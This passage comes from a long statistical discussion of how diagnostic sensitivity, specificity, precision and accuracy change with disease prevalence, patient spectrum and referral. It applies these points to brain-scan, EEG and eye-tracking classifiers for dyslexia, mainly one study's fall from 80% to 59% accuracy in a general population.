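| Precision | 80% | 17% | 7% | 60% |

Precision falls sharply in both samples with 5% prevalence, so it is a poor guide to whether the original figures were inflated.

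A lower sensitivity in the new sample may be due to chance. If the original study had 25 people with the disease, its sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 61–91%, so a sensitivity of 65% in the new sample would not prove that the original figure was inflated. Sometimes sensitivity falls while specificity rises, or the reverse, which may only mean that everyone's scores have shifted relative to the cut-off. The AUROC is more informative in that case, because a uniform shift in the scores doesn't change it.

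A clear fall in both sensitivity and specificity rules out a pure prevalence shift but doesn't prove that the original figures were inflated, because the new patients may be harder to classify, for example if their disease is milder. To separate these explanations, researchers can test the unchanged classifier on new people recruited in the same way at the original clinic. If the original figures were inflated, they should fall there too.

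## Whether sensitivity and specificity stay the same where a disease is rarer

To calculate how a change in prevalence affects a classifier's accuracy, we take its sensitivity and specificity in one group and apply them, unchanged, to another. Medical teaching has long supported this step. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote that the two rates are fixed for any test with only two possible results, and Monaghan and colleagues (2021) took much the same view.

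Sensitivity is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so changing the size of either group doesn't affect them, as long as the people in each group are of the same kind as before. Random re-sampling guarantees that, but a town where a disease is rarer usually differs in other ways too. Its sick people may be less ill, and fewer of its healthy people may have symptoms that resemble the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use the term spectrum effect for the way a test's performance varies with the mix of people tested. They argue that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence only under conditions that rarely hold, such as when people either have the disease or don't, with nothing in between.

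### What the surveys found

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, used 6,909 studies of medical tests to check the textbook view that sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. The studies came from 552 meta-analyses published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and each meta-analysis pooled studies of a test for one condition. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the quarter of studies where the condition was most common with the quarter where it was rarest. Compared with the low-prevalence studies, the odds that a test flagged a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

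They also grouped the studies by prevalence itself, with studies of 25% or less as the baseline. The table applies the resulting odds ratios to a test whose sensitivity and specificity were both 80% in the original studies:

| Prevalence in the original studies | Expected sensitivity at 25% prevalence or less | Expected specificity at 25% prevalence or less |
|---|---|---|
| 26–50% | 74% | 86% |
| 51–75% | 71% | 90% |
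| Over 75% | 67% | 93% |

Where a disease is rarer, tests usually miss a larger share of sick people but give false positives to a smaller share of healthy people. If the rates in the middle row applied at a prevalence of 5%, the test's accuracy would rise from 80% to about 90%, because nearly everyone tested would be healthy. Its precision would be 28%, compared with 17% if both rates had stayed at 80%. The usual trend can't explain why a classifier's accuracy falls where a disease is rarer, because it would raise accuracy.

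An earlier survey of 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies, which Murad and colleagues cite, found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of the meta-analyses. In all eight, specificity was lower where prevalence was higher. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. By the survey's estimate, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5% would raise a specificity of 80% to about 91%, close to the figure from the much larger survey.

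The two surveys differ on whether sensitivity changes with prevalence. The earlier one found no overall trend, and sensitivity rose significantly with prevalence in only two of its meta-analyses. Murad and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies of this question were too small to detect the trend.

Individual tests can differ greatly from the average. In some of the 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity and specificity hardly changed between the lowest and highest prevalence, while in others one of them changed by as much as 40 percentage points. One of the largest changes was for CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the study with the lowest prevalence (25%), the estimated sensitivity was 69% and the specificity 97%. In the study with the highest (82%), they were 98% and 58%.

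A change of this size affects what a doctor should conclude from a scan. At a prevalence of 30%, the likelihood ratio of a positive scan was about 18, so a patient with a positive scan had an 89% chance of having a clot. A doctor who instead used the likelihood ratio of 6.2 from studies with a prevalence of 57% would estimate the same patient's chance at 73%.

### Disease as a cut on a continuum

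Brenner and Gefeller proposed an explanation in 1997, and Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrated it with a similar simulation. Doctors diagnose many diseases by applying a cutoff to a continuous measurement. For example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting blood sugar is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Any single reading contains some error. Someone with a true level of 7.1 can easily get a reading of 6.9, which would miss the disease, but someone with a true level of 12 almost never will. Most errors therefore happen to people close to the cutoff, so a test's sensitivity depends on what proportion of sick people are close to it.

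In their first simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues assumed that the whole population's true values followed a bell curve, and moved its average while keeping the line between healthy and sick at 7. When the average was far below the line, only 2.3% of people were sick, most of them just above the line, and most healthy people were far below it. When the average was almost at the line, half the people were sick, and many of the healthy were just below it. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by up to about 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

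Their second simulation used a population with two humps, one of clearly healthy people and one of clearly sick people, with few in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve. The prevalence was the same in both populations, so the difference came from how many people were close to the line.

A simple example shows how the same test can produce very different results. Imagine that it misclassifies 30% of people close to the line, whether they are sick or healthy, and nobody else:

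| | Patients referred to a specialist | General population | Clear cases and clear non-cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Sick people close to the line | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Healthy people close to the line | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Specificity | 94% | 98.7% | 100% |

Between the specialist's patients and the general population, the test follows the trend in the surveys.

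A test for urinary infections, a paper strip that changes colour when dipped in urine, showed the same effect on sensitivity within a single hospital. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports on 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Doctors first used each patient's symptoms to estimate their chance of infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know these estimates then ran the strip test and a urine culture, which served as the reference standard. Among the 107 patients whom doctors thought more likely than not to be infected, the strip had a sensitivity of 92%. Among the other 259, it was 56%, though with a wide confidence interval (3–79%).

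Differences between patients other than severity can also change a test's sensitivity or specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

The last column of the table describes an extreme-group design, in which researchers compare people who obviously have a condition with people who obviously don't. Sensitivity and specificity both fall when a test moves from that kind of study to the general population, even though the disease is rarer there. In the example, specificity falls from 100% to just 98.7%, because few healthy people are close to the line. If 40% of them were, as might happen with a skill that varies gradually, such as reading, the test would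 wrongly flag 1,140 of the 9,500 healthy people. Its specificity and accuracy would then both be 88%, compared with 100% in the original study.

The usual trend in specificity then reverses. For example, the brain-scan classifier for dyslexia had lower specificity in the sample where dyslexia was rarer.

Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in 1978 that a test will seem better than it is at both confirming and excluding a disease unless researchers choose a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. They also warned that results are biased when the people who interpret the test know the diagnosis, or when the people who make the diagnosis know the test result. Their examples were a blood test for cancer (carcinoembryonic antigen) and one for bacterial infection (nitro-blue tetrazolium), both of which had disappointed doctors after early enthusiasm.

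A similar disappointment followed for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Sackett (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, describes three studies of it as a test for a weakened left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber:

- A British hospital compared patients with normal volunteers, measuring a precursor of BNP. The two groups' results didn't overlap at all, and the researchers called the test a useful diagnostic aid.
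- A Belgian hospital compared patients with severe disease and normal volunteers. The results were again very encouraging, although they used the cut-off that best separated these same two groups.
- British researchers asked family doctors to refer patients with suspected heart failure. Of the 126 patients, about a third had a weakened ventricle. BNP looked much less promising, and the researchers concluded that measuring it routinely was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

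Sackett accepts comparing obvious cases with healthy people as a cheap first step, because a test that can't separate even those groups isn't worth pursuing. But it is a mistake to treat the result as an estimate of how the test will perform in practice.

Usher-Smith and colleagues show the cost of this mistake with a hypothetical family doctor, who wants a test for bacterial infections in patients with coughs and colds. One report compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tests the general population, where 10% have a bacterial infection, and gives 72% and 92%. Among 1,000 of the doctor's patients, 100 of them infected, the two reports predict:

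| | Hospital comparison | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients flagged | 97 | 72 |
| Uninfected patients flagged | 27 | 72 |
| Precision | 78% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 90% |

A doctor who relied on the hospital study would expect about one in five positive results to be wrong, but half would be. The doctor's estimate of 78% precision already corrects for the lower prevalence, but it is still wrong because it uses the wrong sensitivity and specificity. The 92% specificity is somewhat odd, since in the first simulation specificity was already 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rose as the disease became rarer. With a specificity of 95%, the precision would be 62%, still well below 78%.

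Estimates of the size of this bias in real studies vary widely. They usually compare diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds that a test flags a sick person by the odds that it flags a healthy one. A test with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16, and one with 90% for both has a ratio of 81.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They concluded that studies with faulty methods may overestimate a test's accuracy, particularly if their patients aren't representative. They also found that failing to describe the people tested was associated with a diagnostic odds ratio 1.4 times as high.

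A later survey of 487 studies estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9, roughly the effect of raising both sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 90%. But only five of the studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is consistent with no effect. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol problems. In a larger analysis of 705 studies, the difference between case-control studies and others wasn't significant and varied considerably between tests.

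The variation makes sense because "case-control" covers very different studies. Biesheuvel and colleagues drew their controls at random from patients whom doctors already suspected of having a clot, which on average gives the same specificity as testing all of those patients. A study can also recruit healthy volunteers as controls, or keep only the best and worst scorers on a reading test, as an eye-tracking study of dyslexia did. Both of these designs leave out the people a test is most likely to misclassify.

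### Referral as a filter

Referral can change a test's specificity without any change in how ill the patients are. Sackett gives unpublished figures on more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis. Family doctors tended to send patients with tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen, a sign of appendicitis, to hospital whether or not they had the disease, and to keep the others.

| | Family doctors' patients | Hospital surgical patients |
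|---|---|---|
| Have appendicitis | 14% | 63% |
| Have the sign | 21% | 82% |
| Specificity of the sign | 89% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio when the sign is present | 8 | 1 |

Most of the hospital patients without appendicitis were there partly because they had the sign, so it could no longer distinguish them from those with it. Sackett describes the sign's diagnostic value as "used up". Based on the percentages, sensitivity was about 80% in both places, so nearly all the change was in specificity.

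A researcher who studied the sign only in hospital would have concluded that it was useless, although it was valuable to family doctors. Here too, specificity was higher where the disease was rarer. Selecting patients by referral can therefore make a test look worse than it would in the general population. In the survey of 487 studies, those that recruited patients because they had been referred for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had diagnostic odds ratios half as high (confidence interval 0.3 to 0.9). This is roughly equivalent to sensitivity and specificity both falling from 80% to 74%.

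If referral always worked like this, tests would have lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral than after it. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, looked for this pattern in 13 tests, using 156 studies of patients with symptoms. None of the tests showed it. Before referral, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than after it, two had higher values for both, and four had lower values for both.

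One reason is that prevalence didn't always rise after referral. The median was 19% before and 32% after, but family doctors treat most cases of flu and throat infection themselves, so these were no rarer among their patients than among referred patients. Another possible reason is that family doctors don't want to miss a serious disease such as bowel cancer or melanoma, so they record a doubtful sign as present. This would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, as lowering a classifier's cut-off does.

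Two of the tests were less accurate before referral than after it, like a classifier whose accuracy falls outside the clinic. For a stool test for bowel disease, at its lower cut-off, sensitivity was 7 points lower and specificity 19 points lower. For ultrasound scans of the sinuses, sensitivity was 22 points lower and specificity 7 points lower. Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest this was because patients seen before referral were less ill and, for the scans, because the people doing them were less experienced. These differences are uncertain because some of the pooled estimates came from only a few small studies, and the stool-test studies done before referral more often had a high risk of bias.

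### Why prevalence may not be the cause

Whatever makes prevalence differ between studies, such as a different clinic or a different way of choosing patients, can also change sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, by Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, lists several such causes. Some, such as disease severity and referral, change the test's actual performance. A doctor who expects many sick patients may also read scans differently, although a classifier with a fixed cut-off can't do this. Other causes affect only the estimates. For example, if researchers exclude patients who are hard to diagnose, a test will look better than it is.

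Errors in the reference standard can produce the whole trend that Murad and colleagues found, even when the test itself doesn't change. Suppose a test is always right, but the reference standard mislabels 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. If 1,000 of 2,000 people are sick, the reference standard labels 950 of them sick, along with 50 healthy people. Of the 1,000 people labeled sick, the test flags only the 950 who are, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%. Its specificity also appears to be 95%.

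If only 100 of the 2,000 are sick, the reference standard labels 95 of them sick, along with 95 healthy people. The perfect test flags only half of these 190, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%. Its specificity appears to be 99.7%.

We can't separate these explanations using the surveys. Murad and colleagues adjusted for the type of test, the medical specialty, the risk of bias and whether the patients were in hospital. But the setting was mixed or unclear in 60% of the studies in one of their analyses, so the adjustment can have removed only part of the setting's influence. Only 14 of the 92 Cochrane reviews discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on their results. In the survey of 23 meta-analyses, prevalence usually explained the variation in specificity better than any other single characteristic of the studies. This may only be because researchers report prevalence more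 reliably than how ill the patients were or how the patients came to the clinic.

For this reason, the average trend can't be used as a correction formula. A doctor whose patients have a very different prevalence from those in a study has good reason to expect different sensitivity and specificity, but can't tell from the prevalence how much they will differ or in which direction.

The trend is an especially poor guide for classifiers developed on volunteers. Both surveys of prevalence excluded case-control studies, which recruit people already known to be sick or healthy, because the prevalence in such studies is artificial. The results therefore describe only patients whom doctors wanted to test.

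A more direct approach would be to test the same patients before and after referral, but Vijfschagt and colleagues had no studies that did this. They recommend pooling individual patients' records from many studies so that researchers could compare people with similar symptoms in different settings.

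## A brain-scan classifier for dyslexia tested in a general population

Tamboer and colleagues report their dyslexia classifier's sensitivity and specificity in both samples, so we can calculate how much the lower prevalence contributed to the fall in accuracy from 80% to 59%. It accounts for at most 3 percentage points, and the rest came from lower sensitivity and specificity.

### Building the classifier

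The researchers chose the 49 students for their first sample from 480 who had taken part in an earlier study. For each of the 480, they had a record of any past language difficulties, the student's own account of them, and results on tests of skills such as spelling, reading, attention and short-term memory. They chose only students who, beyond reasonable doubt, either had dyslexia or did not. All 49 were native Dutch speakers in the first year of a psychology degree, and 45 were women.

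The researchers averaged three MRI images of each student's brain. Software then picked out the grey matter and fitted each brain to a common template, so that each point in the images corresponded to the same place in every brain. The value at each point represented the local volume of grey matter.

In each of the 10,000 rounds of cross-validation, the researchers trained the classifier on 21 students with dyslexia and 21 without. They subtracted one group's average image from the other's, converted the differences to z-scores (the number of standard deviations from the mean), and kept only the points whose z-score exceeded a threshold. They then trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin, to tell the students with dyslexia from those without.

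Choosing the points in this way causes no leakage, because each round used only the 42 training students. But the researchers chose the threshold by its cross-validated result. They tried 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, found that 4 and 4.5 worked best, then tried 4.25, which worked better than either. They reported results only for 4.25, which left 759 points. In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, choosing settings on the whole sample inflated accuracy much less than choosing measurements on it, so the bias here is probably modest. However, with only 49 students, each additional correct classification raises accuracy by two percentage points, and the best of five results tends to be partly due to luck.

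### Results in the two samples

The 876 people in the second sample were about 23 years old on average. All were native Dutch speakers with at least twelve years of schooling. The researchers had excluded people who had a serious medical condition or an autism diagnosis, or who took psychiatric medication. Sixty people (7%) reported that they had received a dyslexia diagnosis at school.

| | Students | General population |
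|---|---|---|
| People with dyslexia flagged (sensitivity) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| People without dyslexia cleared (specificity) | 21 of 27 (78%) | about 480 of 816 (59%) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 63% |
| Precision | 75% | 11% |
| Negative predictive value | 84% | 96% |
| Share of people flagged | 49% | 43% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The classifier flagged about 376 people in the general population, only 40 of whom had a dyslexia diagnosis. Its negative predictive value was 96%, but 93% of the sample had no diagnosis, so a rule that cleared everyone would have been 93% accurate.

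In the second sample, the classifier flagged 67% of the people with dyslexia and 41% of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 samples, so the classifier had found a real difference between the groups, though a small one and not necessarily dyslexia itself. A test based on accuracy gave weaker evidence. The researchers trained new classifiers on the students with their labels shuffled, so that there was nothing real to learn, and tested these on the 876 people. The real classifier was more accurate than 93% of them, which gives a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. But accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison when only 7% of people have the condition. A useless classifier can match the real one's 59% accuracy by flagging 39% of people at random, and it becomes more accurate if it flags fewer.

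A badly placed cut-off can't explain the weaker result, because the d-prime reported in the paper also fell, from 1.67 in the students to 0.65 in the general population. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d-prime is the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, and moving the cut-off doesn't change it. The fall corresponds to a drop in AUROC from about 0.88 to 0.68. With a d-prime of 0.65, no cut-off gives a balanced accuracy above 63%, which the classifier already had.

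### How much of the fall came from prevalence

The table combines each sample's sensitivity and specificity with each sample's prevalence:

| | Accuracy at 45% prevalence | Accuracy at 7% prevalence | Precision at 45% prevalence | Precision at 7% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 78% | 75% | 21% |
| General population's sensitivity and specificity | 62% | 59% | 57% | 11% |

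If only the prevalence had changed, accuracy would have fallen by 1.5 points, from 79.6% to 78.1%. That is close to the specificity, the lowest accuracy that a fall in prevalence alone could produce. If only sensitivity and specificity had changed, accuracy would have fallen to 62%, and the lower prevalence would then have reduced it by another 3 points. Prevalence therefore explains between 1.5 and 3 points of the 20-point fall.

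Precision fell by 64 points, from 75% to 11%, and here prevalence explains most of the fall. The change in prevalence accounts for 54 of those points if we apply it first and 46 if we apply it last. Even if the classifier had performed as well in the general population as it had among the students, about four in five of the people it flagged would not have had dyslexia.

Tamboer and colleagues did a similar calculation for a hypothetical student sample with ten times as many people without dyslexia, 270 instead of 27. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the accuracy would be about 78%, the negative predictive value 98% and the precision 23%. They call the original predictive values "high but meaningless" because the groups were nearly equal in size. This calculation does not explain why the classifier wrongly flagged 41% of people without dyslexia in the general population, compared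 with 22% of students without dyslexia.

### Why sensitivity and specificity fell

Differences in scanner, sex or age can't explain the lower accuracy in the general sample. Both samples were scanned with the same type of scanner and the same settings. Nearly all the students were women, compared with about half of the general sample, but accuracy was still about 60% when the researchers looked at one sex at a time. It also didn't improve when they kept only people in the same age range as the students.

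Chance is a more serious possibility, because the students' specificity comes from just 27 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 89%, so the 59% in the general population is at the bottom of the range. The general population's 67% sensitivity is well within the students' interval of 61–93%. But for chance to explain the drop, both of the students' rates would have to be overestimates. If the true sensitivity were 67% and the true specificity 59%, a classifier would get at least 39 of 49 students right only about 1% of the time.

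That figure is too low because it treats the 49 results as independent. Varoquaux found that cross-validated results vary more than independent ones would, and the researchers had also picked the best of five thresholds. Luck and selection together could therefore explain a good part of the fall, but probably not all of it. When the researchers shuffled the students' labels and repeated the procedure 1,000 times, the accuracy never reached 80%. This shows that the classifier had learned something, but a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would probably pass the same test.

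The paper also cites the high consistency of the classifications as a sign of reliability. On average, 89% of a student's classifications agreed with the majority, and 94% did for the six students whom the classifier wrongly flagged. However, any two rounds shared at least 20 of their 21 students with dyslexia, so the classifiers were bound to be similar and make the same mistakes.

#### Clear-cut groups

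The students all had either clear dyslexia or clearly none, while the general population included people in between, such as poor readers who never received a diagnosis. As with other extreme-group designs, this could have made both sensitivity and specificity look too high among the students. This explanation fits the results, since both rates fell, but nobody can check it directly because the 876 people took no reading tests.

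The students' results offer little support for the idea that the classifier did worse on borderline cases. If it did, we would expect the four students with dyslexia whom it missed to have had a milder form than the 18 whom it flagged. The researchers found no difference in severity between the two groups, although four people are too few to show much. They did find a correlation of 0.47 between the classifier's scores and the severity of dyslexia, but they calculated it across all 49 students, including those without dyslexia. A classifier that usually puts people in the right group will produce such a correlation even if it can't distinguish mild dyslexia from severe.

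Dyslexia also takes several forms. First-year psychology students with dyslexia have all done well enough at school to reach university, perhaps by compensating for it. A program trained on 22 of them may have learned the features of one form and missed others, which would lower its sensitivity in a broader population.

#### Remedial teaching

Tamboer and colleagues suggest that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the effects of extra teaching. Dutch schoolchildren with dyslexia usually receive it, and practice can change the brain. Van der Molen, Snellings and colleagues (2024) report in *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way* that under current Dutch guidelines, a child is expected to need 45 to 65 hours of this teaching. People without dyslexia who had extra lessons for other reasons might have similar brain changes, and the classifier would flag them too.

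The scans give this idea some support. The students with dyslexia had more grey matter in two areas at the back of the brain, the left and right occipital fusiform gyri, and less in the left inferior parietal lobule. Tamboer and colleagues think the extra tissue may come from training and the missing tissue from genes. The two areas with extra tissue contained 337 of the 402 points in the three main clusters. However, a review cited by van der Molen and colleagues suggests that not every brain difference results from schooling, because it found differences in children at risk of dyslexia before they had learned to read.

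Remedial teaching would have to be implausibly common to be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the classifier flagged people who had received extra lessons as often as it flagged students with dyslexia (82%), and flagged everyone else at the students' false-positive rate (22%). To reach a rate of 41%, about 260 of the 816 people without dyslexia, nearly a third, would have to have received such lessons. The questionnaire data in the paper don't include remedial teaching, so the true number is unknown.

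Screening is most useful for young children who have not yet had any help. If the suggestion is even partly right, the classifier could miss these children because it detects the effects of help, and better statistics wouldn't solve that problem.

#### Errors in the school diagnoses

The researchers had tested the students for dyslexia, but for the general population they had only a questionnaire. People reported whether they had an official certificate of dyslexia and whether anyone had tested them for it at school. Nobody could check the answers against records. Tamboer and colleagues think that 7% may be too low, and that some people with a certificate may not have dyslexia.

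Unrecorded dyslexia makes specificity look too low, because some correct flags count as false alarms. If the true prevalence was 15%, the top of the usual range, then 131 of the 876 people had dyslexia, and the study counted 71 of them among the 816 people without it. With the students' sensitivity and specificity, the classifier would flag 58 of those 71 and 166 of the other 745. The apparent specificity would then fall by 5 points, from 78% to 73%, but the actual fall was 19 points. Unrecorded dyslexia could explain the whole fall only if the true prevalence were over 36%.

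Mistaken certificates would lower the apparent sensitivity, but they would explain the whole fall from 82% to 67% only if about 15 of the 60 people with a diagnosis did not have dyslexia. That is more plausible than a prevalence of 36%, but sensitivity has little effect on accuracy when only 7% of the sample has the condition. Even if the classifier had flagged all 60 people, its accuracy would have been only about 62%.

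The true prevalence also depends on the cutoff researchers use. According to van der Molen and colleagues, the Dutch guidelines recommend treatment for children whose reading or spelling stays about 1.5 standard deviations below average. On a bell curve, 6.7% of children fall below that cutoff, almost exactly the share with a diagnosis in this sample. The same review gives the prevalence of dyslexia as about 4% in one place and 10% in another.

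### Other classifiers based on brain scans

*From brain to education through machine learning* (Nakai, Tirou and Prado, 2024) reviews studies that used brain measurements to predict reading and arithmetic skills. It cites the fall from 80% to 59% as an example of accuracy varying with sample size. This is true only in the sense that a small sample made the first estimate unreliable. Testing a classifier on more people doesn't make it less accurate, and this one was trained on the same 49 students both times.

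Most of the classifiers in the review had no external test. Cui and colleagues (2016) used scans of white matter, the brain's wiring, and Płoński and colleagues (2017) used the shape and thickness of the brain's outer layer in children from three countries. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2018) measured the brain's magnetic fields. *Deep learning classification of reading disability with regional brain volume features* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the relative size of brain regions in children from eight research sites. After the review appeared, *Distinct connectivity patterns between perception and attention-related brain networks characterize dyslexia* (Taran, Gatenyo and colleagues, 2024) used how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a child is at rest.

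| Study | People with and without dyslexia | Prevalence in the sample | Accuracy within the sample | Result in an external sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamboer and colleagues | 22 and 27 | 45% | 80% | 59%, at 7% prevalence |
| Cui and colleagues | 28 and 33 | 46% | 84% | None reported |
| Dimitriadis and colleagues | 25 and 27 | 48% | 97% | None reported |
| Płoński and colleagues | 130 and 106 | 55% | 65% | None reported |
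| Joshi and colleagues | 96 and 96 | 50% | 77% | None reported |
| Taran and colleagues | 65 and 52 | 56% | 79% | None reported |

Two other studies in the review had a second sample, but these samples contained only 10 and 20 children, half of whom were poor readers or had dyslexia. The review lists cross-validation as the method for both studies.

The three studies with more than 100 people have the lowest accuracies, the same pattern that small-sample inflation produces. Nakai and colleagues found that no study of this size exceeded 80% in identifying dyslexia or dyscalculia, a similar difficulty with numbers, except one that reached 94.7% with 148 people. They set it aside because it classified small patches of the images instead of whole brains. Its result is also doubtful because, according to their table, the people with dyslexia had an average age of 11.4 years and the others were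 19 to 30 years old, so the program could have scored well just by telling children from adults.

In half of the 30 studies that focused on particular brain regions, researchers had chosen those regions using the same data they used to test the classifier. Joshi and colleagues' study has a milder form of this problem. They divided their 192 children at random into training and test groups 100 times, keeping the mix of sites similar, but they decided when to stop training based on the error on the test images. This will have raised the 77% somewhat. Every site also contributed children to the training data, so the study doesn't show how well the classifier would work at a ninth site. The researchers report that their first analyses, which ignored differences between sites, gave results that did not carry over from one site to another. They consider the accuracy too low for clinical use.

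Taran and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. If both stayed the same at a prevalence of 7%, its accuracy would fall from 79% to 66%, and its precision would be 16%.

Researchers disagree about whether the brain differences behind some of these classifiers exist. *Multimodal investigation of the neurocognitive deficits underlying dyslexia in adulthood* (2025) compared 19 adults with dyslexia and 19 without, and found disorganised white matter in the first group. A classifier that combined three kinds of scan did better than classifiers using only one. But *No Support for White Matter Alterations in Adults With Dyslexia*, which compared 35 adults with dyslexia and 34 without, found no evidence of such a difference. If a difference is too small to appear reliably in the averages of groups like these, it is unlikely to identify individuals with high accuracy.

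Studies of schizophrenia classifiers give an idea of how much accuracy may fall in an external sample. *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 79.9% in studies that tested classifiers within one dataset and 69.2% in studies that used an independent one. Specificity was 80.5% and 74.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The dyslexia classifier started from almost the same rates. Its sensitivity fell by a similar amount, 15 points compared with 11, but its specificity fell much more, 19 points compared with 6. The comparison is rough because the meta-analysis did not follow the same classifiers from one sample to another.

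### Classifiers based on electrical recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much cheaper than a brain scan and, with portable equipment, could be used in schools. The reported accuracies are also higher. *Electroencephalography-Based Machine Learning for Biomarker Detection in Dyslexia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Eroğlu, 2025) reviews 15 studies, ten of them on dyslexia, and gives accuracies of 82% to 99.2%. Most of the studies used ten-fold cross-validation, stratified so that each part had the same proportion of cases as the whole sample. This measures performance only at the prevalence the researchers chose.

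EEG studies are also prone to a kind of leakage that is less common with scans. Researchers usually cut each person's recording into many short segments and treat each segment as a separate example. If they split the segments at random, the same person appears in both the training and test data. The classifier can learn to recognise the person and repeat the label it saw in training, without learning anything about the disorder. *Detecting high-frequency brain disorder signals using dynamic mode decomposition from EEG* (2026) notes that testing only on people excluded from training gives lower, more realistic results, and describes its own accuracy, measured without this separation, as an upper bound.

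*Discrete wavelet transform-driven optimized deep learning-based framework for dyslexia detection using EEG* used stratified ten-fold cross-validation on 1,734 segments from 26 children with dyslexia and 25 without, or 34 segments per child. Unless researchers keep each child's segments together, this method trains the classifier on about 31 of them and tests it on the other three. The sample then appears to have 1,734 independent cases when it has only 51.

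Van der Molen and colleagues' EEG classifier correctly identified 27 of 28 children with dyslexia and 14 of 15 without, an accuracy of 95%. They tested it by leaving out one child at a time, which avoids the problem with segments. But they used only the 37 of 1,792 measurements per child that differed significantly between the groups. Their diagram of the procedure shows this selection before the split into training and test data, so information about the test children may have influenced which measurements they kept.

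The researchers call the result preliminary for several reasons. They had tested the classifier only on the data used to build it. The children's reading scores were either in the lowest 10% or at least average, a gap that may not exist in an ordinary classroom. Two-thirds of the children had dyslexia, compared with about 4% of the population. At that prevalence, precision would fall from the study's 96% to 38%, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

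## Eye-tracking classifiers for dyslexia and the readers left out of their samples

Eye-tracking studies of dyslexia often leave the same kind of gap between their two groups, and they report some of the highest accuracies in the field. A camera or infrared goggles record where a person looks while reading. The eyes rest on a spot for about a quarter of a second (a fixation), jump forward to the next (a saccade), and sometimes jump back to reread.

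Dutta and colleagues found that people with dyslexia consistently fixate for longer, make shorter forward jumps and look back more often. The usual explanation is that they need more time to recognise each word, so the eye movements result from the reading difficulty rather than cause it.

These differences are a matter of degree. Shalileh, Ignatov and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying dyslexia in school pupils from eye movement and demographic data*, cite a study in which Russian children with dyslexia read sentences as other children do, but about three years behind them. The differences also shrink when the text is easy. Svaricek, Dostalova and colleagues (2025), in *INSIGHT*, had Czech children aged 9 and 10 read aloud, and their classifier's balanced accuracy was 89% on a text for that age but 78% on one for seven- and eight-year-olds. An eye-tracking classifier seems to measure roughly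 how hard a person finds a text, and many people without dyslexia find reading fairly hard.

### The Swedish study

The best-known of these classifiers uses recordings from a long-running Swedish reading project. *Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading* (Nilsson Benfatto, Öqvist Seimyr and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project began in 1989 with 2,165 second-graders, aged 8 and 9. The researchers identified 103 children at high risk of lasting reading difficulties, who had scored in the lowest 5% on two tests of word decoding, the skill of turning written letters into words, and whose teachers had independently reported persistent problems.

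For comparison, the researchers chose 90 children who read words at an average level or better and matched each to a high-risk child of the same sex, first language, school class and non-verbal ability. The sample left out nearly 2,000 of the 2,165 children.

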